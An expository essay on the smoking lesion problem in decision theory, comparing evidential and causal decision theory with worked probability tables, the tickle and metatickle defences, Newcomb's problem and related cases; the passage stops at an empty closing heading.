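# The Smoking Lesion Problem and Whether Decision Theories Can Assume Free Will

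## The smoking lesion case and how to calculate its verdicts

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. In the story, unlike in the real world, smoking is harmless. Some people have a lesion that makes them likely both to smoke and to get cancer, so smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, even though smoking doesn't cause it. A woman who enjoys smoking knows all this but doesn't know whether she has the lesion, and she must decide whether to smoke.

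Two leading theories of rational choice part ways here. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act whose performance would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the act with the best expected effects, and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Abstaining would be good news, since few abstainers have the lesion. It would also do nothing about the lesion. So EDT, applied in the plainest way, recommends abstaining, and CDT recommends smoking. (Functional decision theory, a younger rival under which an agent chooses as if settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, also recommends smoking.)

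The case also bears on free will. The lesion is one of the causes of the woman's choice, yet she deliberates as if the choice were open. It is not obvious whether a decision theory may assume that the choice is open, or even what that assumption would mean.

### Susan and her four conditions

The modern wording comes from Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005), which *The Philosophical Review* published in 2007. In Egan's version, Susan knows that smoking and lung cancer are correlated because a single condition tends to cause both. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Egan asks readers to set their theories aside, imagine being Susan, and say whether they would smoke and whether they would think themselves irrational for it. He finds it clear that she should smoke.

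The problem needs four conditions:

- The lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer. It produces both and so correlates them, though neither produces the other.
- Smoking has no effect on cancer. The lesion *screens off* smoking from cancer: once someone knows whether Susan has the lesion, learning whether she smokes tells them nothing more about her chance of cancer.
- Susan prefers smoking to abstaining with cancer, and also without it.
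- Susan cannot observe the lesion. Egan leaves this unstated, but if a scan had already shown her the lesion (or its absence), smoking could bring no further news about it, and EDT would recommend smoking as well.

This list leaves open how the lesion gets people to smoke. It might cause a craving or affect how they reason, and much of the later dispute depends on which it does.

### From Fisher's genotype to Susan

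The common-cause story began as a serious hypothesis. By the 1950s, British researchers had found a strong association between cigarettes and lung cancer, and the *British Medical Journal*'s editors wanted the public warned of the danger. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher objected. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, a pair of letters to the journal, Fisher (1957) gave two ways to explain the association without cigarettes causing cancer. Incipient cancer might lead people to smoke, or a person's genotype might influence both smoking and cancer.

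Fisher noticed that a hypothesis of this kind can also explain evidence that seems to show tobacco is harmful. People who give up smoking fare like non-smokers or light smokers, but he denied that this was independent confirmation that smoking causes cancer. He thought it only restated the association that needed explaining. If the genotype explained the whole association, giving up would be a sign of having the safer genes but would not protect the quitter from cancer. Susan is in the same position when she thinks about abstaining.

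A year later Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, reported data on the smoking habits of German twins. Distinct differences in habits appeared in 24 per cent of identical pairs and 51 per cent of fraternal pairs. Fisher concluded that genes have a considerable influence on who smokes and what they smoke, which supports one half of the hypothesis. For the other half, that the genes behind smoking also raise the risk of lung cancer, he had an expectation and some analogies from mice and stomach cancer. The blog post *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) treats his error as settled and discusses how so good a statistician could have made it, suggesting that his conservative politics may have been one factor.

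According to Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tobacco companies promoted the common-cause explanation because they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. This presumes that it is rational to keep smoking if you believe the explanation, which someone who follows EDT would deny.

In philosophy, the same structure appears in Nozick's (1969) *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, which presents a puzzle about genes alongside one about a predictor. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them had a fatal hereditary disease and a hereditary tendency to choose an intellectual life. The son mildly prefers an academic career to an athletic one. Choosing the academic career would be evidence that he will die of the disease, but he has either already inherited the disease or he hasn't. Nozick saw a weakness in his own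 example, since the man's *preference* for the academic life should be as strong evidence about his father as the choice would be. That remark anticipates the tickle defence of EDT, the argument that an agent who notices its desire to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, used this pattern to argue for a separate causal theory. In their example, King David wants to send for Bathsheba, another man's wife. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and seldom lose their thrones. Uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and often lose their thrones, but their sneaky bearing causes the revolts, not their injustice. David does not know which kind of king he is, so sending for Bathsheba would be a sign that he may lose his throne but would not cause him to lose it.

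In a 1981 paper, David Lewis gave CDT the formula that Egan uses and complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Egan quotes the phrase, and in a footnote to Susan's story he cites Nozick, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Ellery Eells. He presents her case as a typical example of a medical puzzle already common in the literature. His own target is CDT, which he goes on to attack with a companion case about a murder lesion.

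Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, discusses realistic cases of this family in the fourth chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He had earlier argued, in *Smokers and psychos* (2010), that Egan's new cases add nothing to whatever case against CDT already existed. So a defender of EDT rejected an argument against CDT, which suggests that philosophers' views on these cases don't divide neatly according to which theory they defend.

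### The numbers, and why dominance is not enough

Suppose one person in five has the lesion. Of the people with it, 80 per cent smoke; of the people without it, 20 per cent smoke. Cancer strikes 90 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, and within each group smoking makes no difference. A thousand people then divide up like this:

| | People | Get cancer | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
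| Lesion, smoke | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| Lesion, abstain | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| No lesion, smoke | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| No lesion, abstain | 640 | 32 | 5% |

The last column shows the screening off, since smokers and abstainers within each group get cancer at the same rate. In the two groups combined, smokers get cancer much more often than abstainers (152 of 320, compared with 68 of 680).

A *conditional probability* expresses what one fact indicates about another. The probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that Y holds. Here P(lesion | smoke) is 160/320, or 0.5, and P(lesion | abstain) is 40/680, or about 0.059. Susan's *credence* in a claim is the probability she assigns to it. For now, she takes her credences from the table, as if she were someone chosen at random from the thousand people.

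*Utility* measures how much Susan wants an outcome. Smoking is worth +10 to her and cancer −100, and the two add up, so smoking and getting cancer is worth −90. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If Susan has the lesion, her chance of cancer is 0.9 whatever she does, which gives the left-hand column below. Without the lesion, it is 0.05.

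| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −80 | +5 |
| Abstain | −90 | −5 |

Smoking is better by 10 in both columns, so it *dominates* not smoking, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world. But choosing a dominant act can be a bad mistake if the act affects how likely each state is. Schwarz's chapter and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* both use the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail, so by dominance she should not study. This reasoning fails because studying changes how likely she is to pass. In Schwarz's version, studying raises her chance from 0.2 to 0.9, and with those probabilities studying scores 0.1 and not studying scores −0.6.

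Dominance reasoning is sound only where the states are independent of the acts, and this independence can be causal or probabilistic. Nothing Susan does now will affect whether she has the lesion, so the lesion is *causally* independent of her act. It is not *probabilistically* independent, because her credence in it is 0.5 given smoking and 0.059 given abstaining. A causal decision theorist requires only causal independence, and therefore accepts the dominance argument and concludes that Susan should smoke. An evidential decision theorist requires probabilistic independence, and therefore rejects both this argument and the student's. Schwarz treats this as the point where the two theories divide, and the rest of the arithmetic follows from it.

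### What EDT recommends

Write K for a state of the world, A for an act, and u for utility. The evidential value of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(K and A)

where Σ means adding up over all the states. Each state gets the weight it would have if the agent learned that she was going to perform the act. For Susan the two states are lesion and no lesion, and the calculation runs:

- P(cancer | smoke) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475
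- P(cancer | abstain) = 0.059 × 0.9 + 0.941 × 0.05 = 0.1
- V(smoke) = 10 − 0.475 × 100 = −37.5
- V(abstain) = 0 − 0.1 × 100 = −10

Under EDT, abstaining scores 27.5 higher than smoking. The probability of cancer is 0.375 higher given that Susan smokes than given that she abstains, and EDT recommends abstaining only when this difference, multiplied by the disutility of cancer, exceeds the pleasure of smoking. If that pleasure is worth 10, the disutility of cancer must be more than about 26.7. If it were 20, smoking would score 0.5 and abstaining −2, so EDT and CDT would agree that Susan should smoke. With a common cause, the theories therefore disagree only when the correlation is strong enough, and the illness bad enough, to outweigh the pleasure.

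The formula has no term for causation. If cigarettes actually raised the risk of cancer from 0.1 to 0.475, the evidential scores would still be −37.5 and −10. Schwarz concludes from his own toy model, where smoking scores −7 and abstaining −2, that it makes no difference to someone who follows EDT in this simple way whether smoking causes cancer or only indicates it. This does seem odd, because Susan would give up a pleasure to avoid a piece of evidence, without affecting whether she gets cancer.

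Schwarz acknowledges that EDT still has attractions. Conditional probability is a clear notion, while philosophers still disagree about what causation is. An act's evidential score also equals its desirability, by the axiom on which Richard Jeffrey built his theory of utility. A causal decision theorist therefore has to accept that a rational agent will sometimes knowingly choose the less desirable of two acts.

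An evidential decision theorist can also argue that abstaining is better because, among the thousand people, abstainers average −10 and smokers average −37.5. Schwarz answers the same argument in Newcomb's problem by pointing out that people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by upgrading the ticket. In the table, abstainers do better on average because 640 of the 680 never had the lesion. The 40 who had it get cancer as often as the smokers who had it, and they also miss the enjoyment of smoking.

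### What CDT recommends

CDT's treatment is easy to see on a causal diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. *Causal decision theories*, an introductory article that draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal models, gives an example in which the season affects both the rain and a garden sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, but someone who switches it on herself does not, because she started the water. Setting a variable from outside in this way is called an *intervention*. On the diagram, it erases the arrows leading into the variable and keeps those leading out.

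Susan's diagram has two arrows, one from the lesion to smoking and one from the lesion to cancer. No arrow runs from smoking to cancer. If she treats her smoking as an intervention, the arrow from the lesion to smoking is removed. Smoking is then no longer evidence of the lesion, so her credence that she has the lesion stays at 0.2 whether or not she smokes.

Lewis's formula gets to the same place without diagrams:

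U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A)

This formula differs from the evidential one only in using P(K) instead of P(K | A). The states must now be what Lewis called *dependency hypotheses*, which specify fully how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does. A rough example is "I have the lesion, so my chance of cancer is 0.9 whether or not I smoke." The agent weights these hypotheses by her current credences and uses the same weights for every act.

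- P(cancer) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, for both acts
- U(smoke) = 10 − 0.22 × 100 = −12
- U(abstain) = 0 − 0.22 × 100 = −22

Smoking scores 10 higher than not smoking, which is the value of smoking. The order stays the same however bad cancer is, because its disvalue enters both calculations equally. The credence of 0.2 doesn't affect the order either, since raising it to 0.9 would lower both scores by the same large amount.

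Other versions of CDT give the same verdict. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the agent weights each outcome of an act by the probability that it would occur if she performed the act (for example, the probability of "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer"). The philosopher Brian Skyrms separates the factors an agent cannot influence from those she can, and averages over the ones she cannot influence using their present probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that these formulations agree wherever a case meets their background assumptions. In a talk on act probabilities, James Joyce, a prominent defender of CDT, states their shared idea for common-cause cases, which is that the decision maker should ignore the purely evidential value of her acts.

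One of Schwarz's arguments about Newcomb's problem carries over to Susan and seems to me-free arithmetic hard to shake.

[Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "One of Schwarz's arguments about Newcomb's problem carries over to Susan."]

In an example adapted from Schwarz, Susan has a friend who has seen her brain scan and wants the best for her. The friend will advise smoking whatever the scan shows, because smoking has the higher payoff both with the lesion (−80 rather than −90) and without it (5 rather than −5). Susan knows this before she hears the advice, and it is hard to see why the friend would have to exist for her to follow it. An evidential decision theorist can reply that Susan has to act on her own information, not her friend's, but her own information includes the fact that a better-informed friend would advise smoking.

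### Newcomb's problem

The standard dispute between the two theories concerns Newcomb's problem, which Nozick's 1969 paper introduced and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a transparent box that holds £1,000 and an opaque box that holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record examined her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that one, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing can change the contents now. Schwarz calculates that if the player is 95 per cent confident in the forecast, EDT gives one box a score of 950,000 and both boxes 51,000. CDT recommends both boxes, since they hold £1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever is in it. With these prizes, EDT recommends one box whenever the predictor's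 accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. Since such low accuracy is enough, Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes versions that could take place with present-day methods, and argues that in those versions the player should take both boxes.

Susan's problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The forum post *Counterfactuals* compares the cigarette to the £1,000, a small gain, and cancer to the missing million, a big loss. In both problems, the small gain is evidence of the big loss but does not cause it. Schwarz reports that philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years with no consensus in sight, whereas Egan says that cases like Susan's converted many philosophers, including him, to CDT. Anyone who takes one box and also smokes needs a relevant difference between the predictor and the lesion, and the payoffs alone do not provide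 one.

### Three meanings of "assuming free will"

When Susan uses CDT to calculate whether to smoke, she reasons as if the lesion did not influence her choice. Saying that she assumes free will is ambiguous, because the phrase can refer to three different claims, and she could accept any one of them without the others.

Free will might mean that Susan's choice has no cause. This contradicts the story, in which the lesion raises the rate of smoking from 20 to 80 per cent. If Susan were an exception and her choice had no cause, her smoking would not be evidence about whether she has the lesion. EDT would then use a lesion probability of 0.2 for both acts, score them −12 and −22, and agree with CDT. This assumption therefore removes the puzzle instead of solving it. People who discuss these problems generally do not need the assumption either. Neal stipulates that players in Newcomb's problem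 are "free" to reconsider, but says he means the word in its ordinary sense, which need not imply indeterminism.

Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, still poses a problem for CDT, which McNamara (2024) explains in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*. The classic form of CDT relies on claims about what would happen if the agent chose otherwise. On the standard account of such conditionals, if the laws are deterministic, a different choice today would require either a violation of the laws or a different distant past. Even if Susan admits that her choice has causes, she still has to explain what she is supposing when she supposes that she abstains.

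A more modest claim is that Susan may *evaluate* her choice as if it were cut off from its causes, which is what erasing the arrow on the diagram does. This is a rule about calculation, so Susan can follow it without contradiction even if she believes that her lesion (if she has one) is pushing her towards smoking. But the rule needs a justification, because Susan's decision is one of the variables in her own diagram, whereas the person who switches on the sprinkler is outside the system of seasons and rain.

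Finally, the phrase might mean that Susan has no credence about what she will choose while she deliberates. The philosopher Isaac Levi held this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes as "deliberation crowds out prediction". It is a claim about her state of mind, not about the causes of her choice. It would be a direct problem for EDT. P(lesion | smoke) is defined as a ratio with the probability of smoking as its denominator, so if Susan assigns no such probability, the evidential calculation cannot begin. Joyce answers that CDT can do without credences about one's own acts, but that a deliberating agent may legitimately have them. The running example assumes that Susan has them. If her credence in the lesion is 0.2 overall, 0.5 given smoking and 0.059 given abstaining, she is committed to a credence of 0.32 that she will smoke.

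## Finding how the lesion acts on the choice

So far Susan has taken her credences from the table of a thousand people, as if she knew nothing else about herself. But she can probably tell whether she wants a cigarette. If the lesion gets people to smoke by making them want to, then once she notices the desire, smoking may give her no further evidence that she has the lesion. EDT's recommendation therefore depends on how the lesion works.

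### The tickle defence

Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a desire to smoke, and that Susan can tell whether she has this desire. If she has it, she probably has the lesion, but smoking is no further evidence of it, because people with the desire who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who abstain. If she lacks the desire, she is less likely to have the lesion, and smoking doesn't change that. In both cases, the only remaining difference between smoking and abstaining is the pleasure of the cigarette, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

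The name comes from a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem that Khan (2023) recounts in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. The player feels a tickle in his little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Once he has checked his finger, he can't learn anything more about the box from his choice.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed bases the argument on two premises. The first is that the lesion affects the choice only through the agent's prior beliefs and desires. The second is that she knows these beliefs and desires well enough that her choice provides no further evidence about the lesion. The first premise seems natural for smoking, since addictive drugs are thought to affect what people want, and most of the dispute is about the second.

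### A desire that Susan can observe

Suppose the desire occurs with probability 0.875 in people with the lesion and 0.125 in people without it. People who have the desire smoke with probability 0.9 and people who lack it smoke with probability 0.1, whether or not they have the lesion. These numbers give the same smoking rates as before (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8 with the lesion, and 0.2 without it). The desire is a craving that comes before the cigarette, and smoking is still worth +10 to Susan whether or not she has the craving.

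Ten thousand people would divide up like this:

| | People | Have the lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire, smoke | 2,475 | 1,575 | 63.6% |
| Desire, abstain | 275 | 175 | 63.6% |
| No desire, smoke | 725 | 25 | 3.4% |
| No desire, abstain | 6,525 | 225 | 3.4% |

Among people with the desire, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often, and the same holds among people without it. So the desire screens off the lesion from smoking. If Susan knows that she has the desire, EDT's calculation becomes:

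- P(lesion | desire) = 0.636, whether or not she smokes
- P(cancer | desire) = 0.636 × 0.9 + 0.364 × 0.05 = 0.591
- V(smoke) = 10 − 59.1 = −49.1
- V(abstain) = 0 − 59.1 = −59.1

Learning that she has the desire is very bad news, since it raises her chance of cancer from 0.22 to 0.591. But it affects both acts equally, and smoking scores 10 more than abstaining, the same margin as under CDT. If she knows she lacks the desire, her chance of cancer is about 0.079. Smoking then scores 2.1 and abstaining −7.9, so she smokes in that case too.

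*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) describes the manoeuvre from a causal theorist's point of view. To remove a misleading correlation, a statistician holds fixed the *confounder*, the factor responsible for it. The desire lies on the path from the lesion to smoking, so holding it fixed removes the correlation just as holding the lesion fixed would. Vassend thinks that sophisticated versions of EDT imitate CDT in this way. That is a little unfair to Susan, because she doesn't need a causal diagram to identify the desire. She already knows about it, and EDT requires her to use everything she knows.

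### From a tickle to a full description of the mind

A felt craving is a convenient example, but some causes might influence people without producing a distinctive feeling. The philosopher Ellery Eells therefore proposed something more general in an article of 1981 and a book of 1982. As Khan reconstructs his argument, decision theory says that beliefs and desires determine what a rational agent does. A common cause can then affect her act only by affecting those beliefs and desires. Let T be a proposition that describes all of them. Philosophers call it a *metatickle*, and Eells thought that an agent has access to it even when she feels no tickle. His argument then has three steps:

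- Given T, the lesion makes no difference to what she does: P(smoke | T and lesion) = P(smoke | T and no lesion).
- She knows T, so her credence in it is 1 and it can drop out: P(smoke | lesion) = P(smoke | no lesion).
- Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so P(lesion | smoke) = P(lesion | abstain).

The probabilities in the last two steps are Susan's after she has taken T into account. They are consistent with the population rates of 0.8 and 0.2. In the example, where the desire serves as T, both probabilities in the second step are 0.9 for someone who knows she has the desire.

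Richard Jeffrey reached a similar result without mentioning common causes. He held that an agent should judge her acts by the credences and desires she expects to have at the end of deliberation, because those are the ones she will act on. By then she has taken account of what her decision reveals about her. (This is the idea behind ratifiability, the requirement that an act still look best on the supposition that one has decided on it.)

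Neither version explains very well how an agent comes to know her own mind so completely. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* tries to fill this gap with a model of deliberation. It starts from a model by Brian Skyrms, in which the agent's probability of choosing an act rises while that act looks better than the alternative and falls while it looks worse, and she keeps updating her other credences as this happens. She can get stuck at an intermediate probability, where the two acts look equally good. Huttegger, who calls his proposal modest, argues that a better account of rational deliberation lets the agent break the correlation between her act and the state of the world as she deliberates, and so acquire the self-knowledge Eells had assumed.

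Khan tests the tickle defence on a harder problem. Death has told a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay a small cost to flee to Aleppo, but Death is good at predicting where she will be. Whichever city she leans towards starts to look like the wrong one. Khan finds that where deliberation ends in this problem depends on exactly how the tickle works, whereas in Newcomb's problem it ends with the dominant act however the tickle works. Susan's problem also has a dominant act, so this limitation matters less for her than for the general project of reconciling EDT with CDT.

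### When introspection is unreliable

Now suppose that Susan can misread her own desire. Introspection gives her a positive or negative signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not she has the desire. Whether people smoke still depends on the desire itself, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

Suppose the signal is positive. On this evidence alone, her credence that she has the desire rises to about 0.6. She isn't certain, so her act is further evidence. If she smokes, she probably has the desire, and if she abstains, the signal was probably a false alarm.

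| After a positive signal | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| P(desire) | 0.932 | 0.144 |
| P(lesion) | 0.595 | 0.121 |
| P(cancer) | 0.556 | 0.153 |
| Evidential value | −45.6 | −15.3 |

EDT again recommends abstaining, by a margin of about 30, compared with 27.5 when she had no introspective evidence. It also recommends abstaining after a negative signal, scoring smoking −21.5 and abstaining −8.5. CDT uses her credence in the lesion after the signal and before the act, which is about 0.397 when the signal is positive. It then scores smoking −28.8 and abstaining −38.8, so it favors smoking by the usual 10.

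With these numbers, her introspection must be right about 99 per cent of the time before EDT recommends smoking after a positive signal, and about 93 per cent of the time before it recommends smoking after a negative one. The defence therefore works only if she has much more than a rough sense of what she wants. These thresholds depend on the payoffs and would be lower if cancer were less bad or smoking more pleasant.

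The accuracy of the signal matters here only because the act depends on something Susan can't fully see. If people instead smoked when they *believed* they had the desire, smoking would depend on the signal alone. The signal would then screen off the lesion completely, even if it were right only 80 per cent of the time, because Susan would be observing everything her act depended on.

### Must a rational agent know what she wants?

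Khan lists a 1981 paper by David Lewis among the criticisms of the metatickle approach. Lewis allowed that the defence might work for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also be able to advise people who fall short of that. Susan, with her 80 per cent signal, is such a person. She still has to decide whether to smoke, and telling her that the problem would be easier if she knew herself better doesn't help her do that.

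*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's fourth chapter, goes further and denies that rationality requires this self-knowledge. Ahmed had suggested, citing the philosopher Paul Horwich, that an agent who lacked full information about her credences and utilities couldn't apply a decision rule. The post replies that decision theory requires only that she choose whatever maximises expected utility given her actual beliefs and desires. She could do this reliably without being able to report any of them, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. It also isn't clearly unrealistic to suppose that hidden desires drive some of what people do, since many popular psychological theories say so.

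Ahmed offers two ways to manage with less information. One is that deliberation might supply what is missing. As Susan decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and so learns about her desire before she acts. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* gives a convincing reply. If Susan is already certain that she will smoke, smoking gives her no new evidence, but she has also finished deciding, and the evidential value of abstaining is no longer defined. If she is only fairly confident, smoking is still evidence that she has the lesion. For example, if her credence that she will smoke rises from 0.32 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, her credence in the lesion rises to about 0.46. But that credence is still 0.5 given smoking and 0.059 given abstaining, so EDT still assigns −37.5 to smoking and −10 to abstaining.

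Ahmed's other argument starts by supposing that EDT does tell Susan to abstain. Suppose she knows that smoking is the worse news, and knows that if she abstains, this will be her reason. She would then learn from abstaining only that she responds to bad news as EDT recommends. She would learn nothing about the lesion, so smoking wasn't worse news after all, which contradicts the initial supposition.

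*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* answers with a more detailed version of the story. A gene separately causes cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else wants to smoke only slightly, if at all. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know this, and she can't tell by introspection how strong her desire is. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be excellent evidence that she doesn't have it. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because she doesn't know how much she wants to smoke and so doesn't know whether smoking is worse news for her. The post is tentative about whether the story is coherent. If it is, EDT has a problem even if nobody ever faces such a choice.

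Bas van Fraassen attacked the premise about causation instead. He suggested that the lesion might affect whether people carry out their decisions, so that some who decide to abstain smoke anyway. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses his idea in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Each prisoner might slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and their tendencies to slip are correlated. Knowing his own beliefs and desires doesn't help a prisoner, because the slips don't come from them. Ahmed replies that Susan's real options in such a case are *trying* to smoke and not trying. Smoking may be evidence of the lesion, but trying to smoke isn't, so EDT recommends trying. This reply works, which leaves the premise about self-knowledge as the weaker of the two.

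### What the defence achieves

Neal finds the tickle defence perhaps too clever, and doubts that it explains why nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke. People may simply be applying CDT intuitively, and the tickle defence may be a later attempt to remove causation from their reasoning.

This doesn't refute the defence, which is about what EDT recommends, not why people agree with it. But the calculation with the unreliable signal gives Neal's suspicion some support. If people approved of smoking because they thought Susan's desire to smoke had already given her the evidence that she has the lesion, they should change their minds on hearing that her introspection is right 80 per cent of the time, and change them back at 99 per cent. It would be surprising if many did. The thought that smoking can't give her the lesion supports smoking equally at both levels of accuracy.

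Ahmed's reply doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. If Susan can observe the desire, smoking is the right choice under both EDT and CDT, so her case can't show which theory is correct. In Neal's account of the reply, someone who can sense this desire, or "tickle", isn't in a real smoking lesion situation. This defends EDT against the ordinary version of the story, but not against versions where the desire is hidden. In those, an evidential decision theorist has to say either that the case is too unrealistic to matter or that Susan should abstain. Neal instead looks for disagreement between the theories in lesions that act on a person's decision rule.

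### Paying for better news

Because the tickle defence makes Susan's case hard to use against EDT, some critics have looked for a case where it doesn't apply. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a prisoner called John. His captors toss a fair coin and will free him if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. If it landed tails, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round also shows red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

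If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 0.9 chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it, so it is weaker evidence of tails. Paying therefore lowers his credence that he will be tortured, and under EDT he should pay if he minds torture enough. But paying can't change how the coin landed, so under CDT he should keep his dollar. He should also keep it under functional decision theory, because the output of his decision procedure doesn't influence the coin either.

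An evidential decision theorist could question the probabilities. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John's credence about the coin should respond only to what he learns about the world as a whole, not to what he learns about his place in it. He would then learn from seeing red only that at least one of the two lights is red. Isaacs and Levinstein show that his credence in torture would then be about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so he should not pay according to EDT.

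They answer by changing the case slightly. A second fair coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. John never has the same experience twice, so the thesis no longer makes a difference. Suppose he sees a dim red light:

| | Pays | Doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| P(dim red light, if tails) | 0.945 | 0.9 |
| P(dim red light, if heads) | 0.145 | 0.1 |
| P(tails, given a dim red light) | 0.867 | 0.9 |

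Paying makes a dim red light more likely by 0.045 whichever way the coin landed. The proportional increase is much larger after heads, so the light becomes a weaker sign of tails. But half of the people in John's position are tortured whether they pay or not. Isaacs and Levinstein compare paying with giving a company money to send you false migraine warnings, so that each warning is less worrying. They add that the usual argument for EDT, that its followers end up better off, fails here because those who pay suffer just as much torture and have less money.

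Isaacs and Levinstein say that the tickle defence plainly can't help, because what matters is John's actual choice, and no prior feeling screens that off. This holds as long as John is certain that he always makes the same choice. If he doesn't pay now, he can infer that he didn't pay in the other round, whatever else he knows about his mind. But they also say that they assume this certainty only for simplicity, and without it Eells's defence may work. Suppose John thinks that he *probably* makes the same choice, and only because he has the same beliefs and desires in both rounds. If he knows what those are, he may learn little more about the other choice from his present one.

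Evidential decision theorists' best reply is probably to add a ratifiability requirement, which Isaacs and Levinstein accept would plausibly change EDT's verdict. They are sceptical of such requirements, partly because these sometimes rule out every available act, and they are arguing against EDT without one. An evidential decision theorist might also dispute the comparison with an ostrich. Ahmed reserves that charge for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but object that paying is foolish, whatever one calls it. That seems right, and John's case is stronger against EDT than Susan's in one respect, because she would at least be giving up a cigarette for a real sign of health, whereas John pays to make a signal less informative.

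### When it is best to do nothing

Vassend argues against EDT from an everyday situation with no predictor, lesion or memory loss. Someone's computer works well most of the time but sometimes freezes. She knows nothing about computers and there is no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone, and she can work this out from two claims:

- Leaving the computer alone won't influence how likely it is to work well.
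- Interfering with it will make it less likely to work well.

Vassend objects that EDT can't represent both claims as true. EDT can express influence only through conditional probabilities, so "won't influence" has to mean that the probability that the computer works well, given that she leaves it alone, equals its overall probability of working well. But the overall probability is an average across what she might do. Suppose the computer has a 0.9 chance of working well if she leaves it alone and 0.5 if she interferes, and her credence that she will leave it alone is 0.8. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving it alone raises this to 0.9, so by EDT's measure it does have an influence. If the probability given one option is below the average, the probability given the other must be above it, unless she is certain what she will do.

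Holding confounders fixed, as the tickle defence in effect does, makes no difference, because the same averaging happens within each group. CDT avoids this difficulty because leaving the computer alone is not an intervention on a causal diagram. Every arrow and probability therefore stays as it was, whereas interfering changes them for the worse.

A defender of EDT can reply that the theory still gives the right answer. It compares 0.9 with 0.5 and recommends leaving the computer alone, without using the overall figure of 0.82. Vassend anticipates this reply and gives three responses. First, if theorists may justify their probabilities however they like, the difference between EDT and CDT disappears. Second, people often have no precise probabilities and have to rely on inferences like this one. Third, a complete theory of rational action should capture the reasons for a choice as well as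 the verdict.

The point about precision is the easiest to answer, since the owner needs only a rough judgement that the computer is more likely to work if she leaves it alone. The difference from CDT need not disappear either, because an evidential decision theorist tells people to use all their evidence rather than choose their probabilities freely, and Susan's unreliable signal shows that this can still lead to a different choice from CDT's. The demand for reasons is harder to dismiss, because the owner's judgement surely comes from her beliefs about causes, as does Susan's belief that her desire screens off the lesion. An evidential decision theorist can accept this and still hold that causal knowledge helps people find the right probabilities but has no further role in the choice.

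## Checking whether the statistics apply to the person deciding

An evidential decision theorist may use causal knowledge, but she still has to work out which probabilities apply to her. Most of Susan's probabilities come from a table in which 320 out of a thousand people smoke. Suppose instead that all thousand follow EDT and know how the lesion works, but can't tell whether they have it and feel no desire that would indicate it. If each of them scores smoking at −37.5 and abstaining at −10, they all abstain. Nobody smokes, with or without the lesion, so the correlation that worried them no longer exists in this group.

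### A recommendation that removes its own evidence

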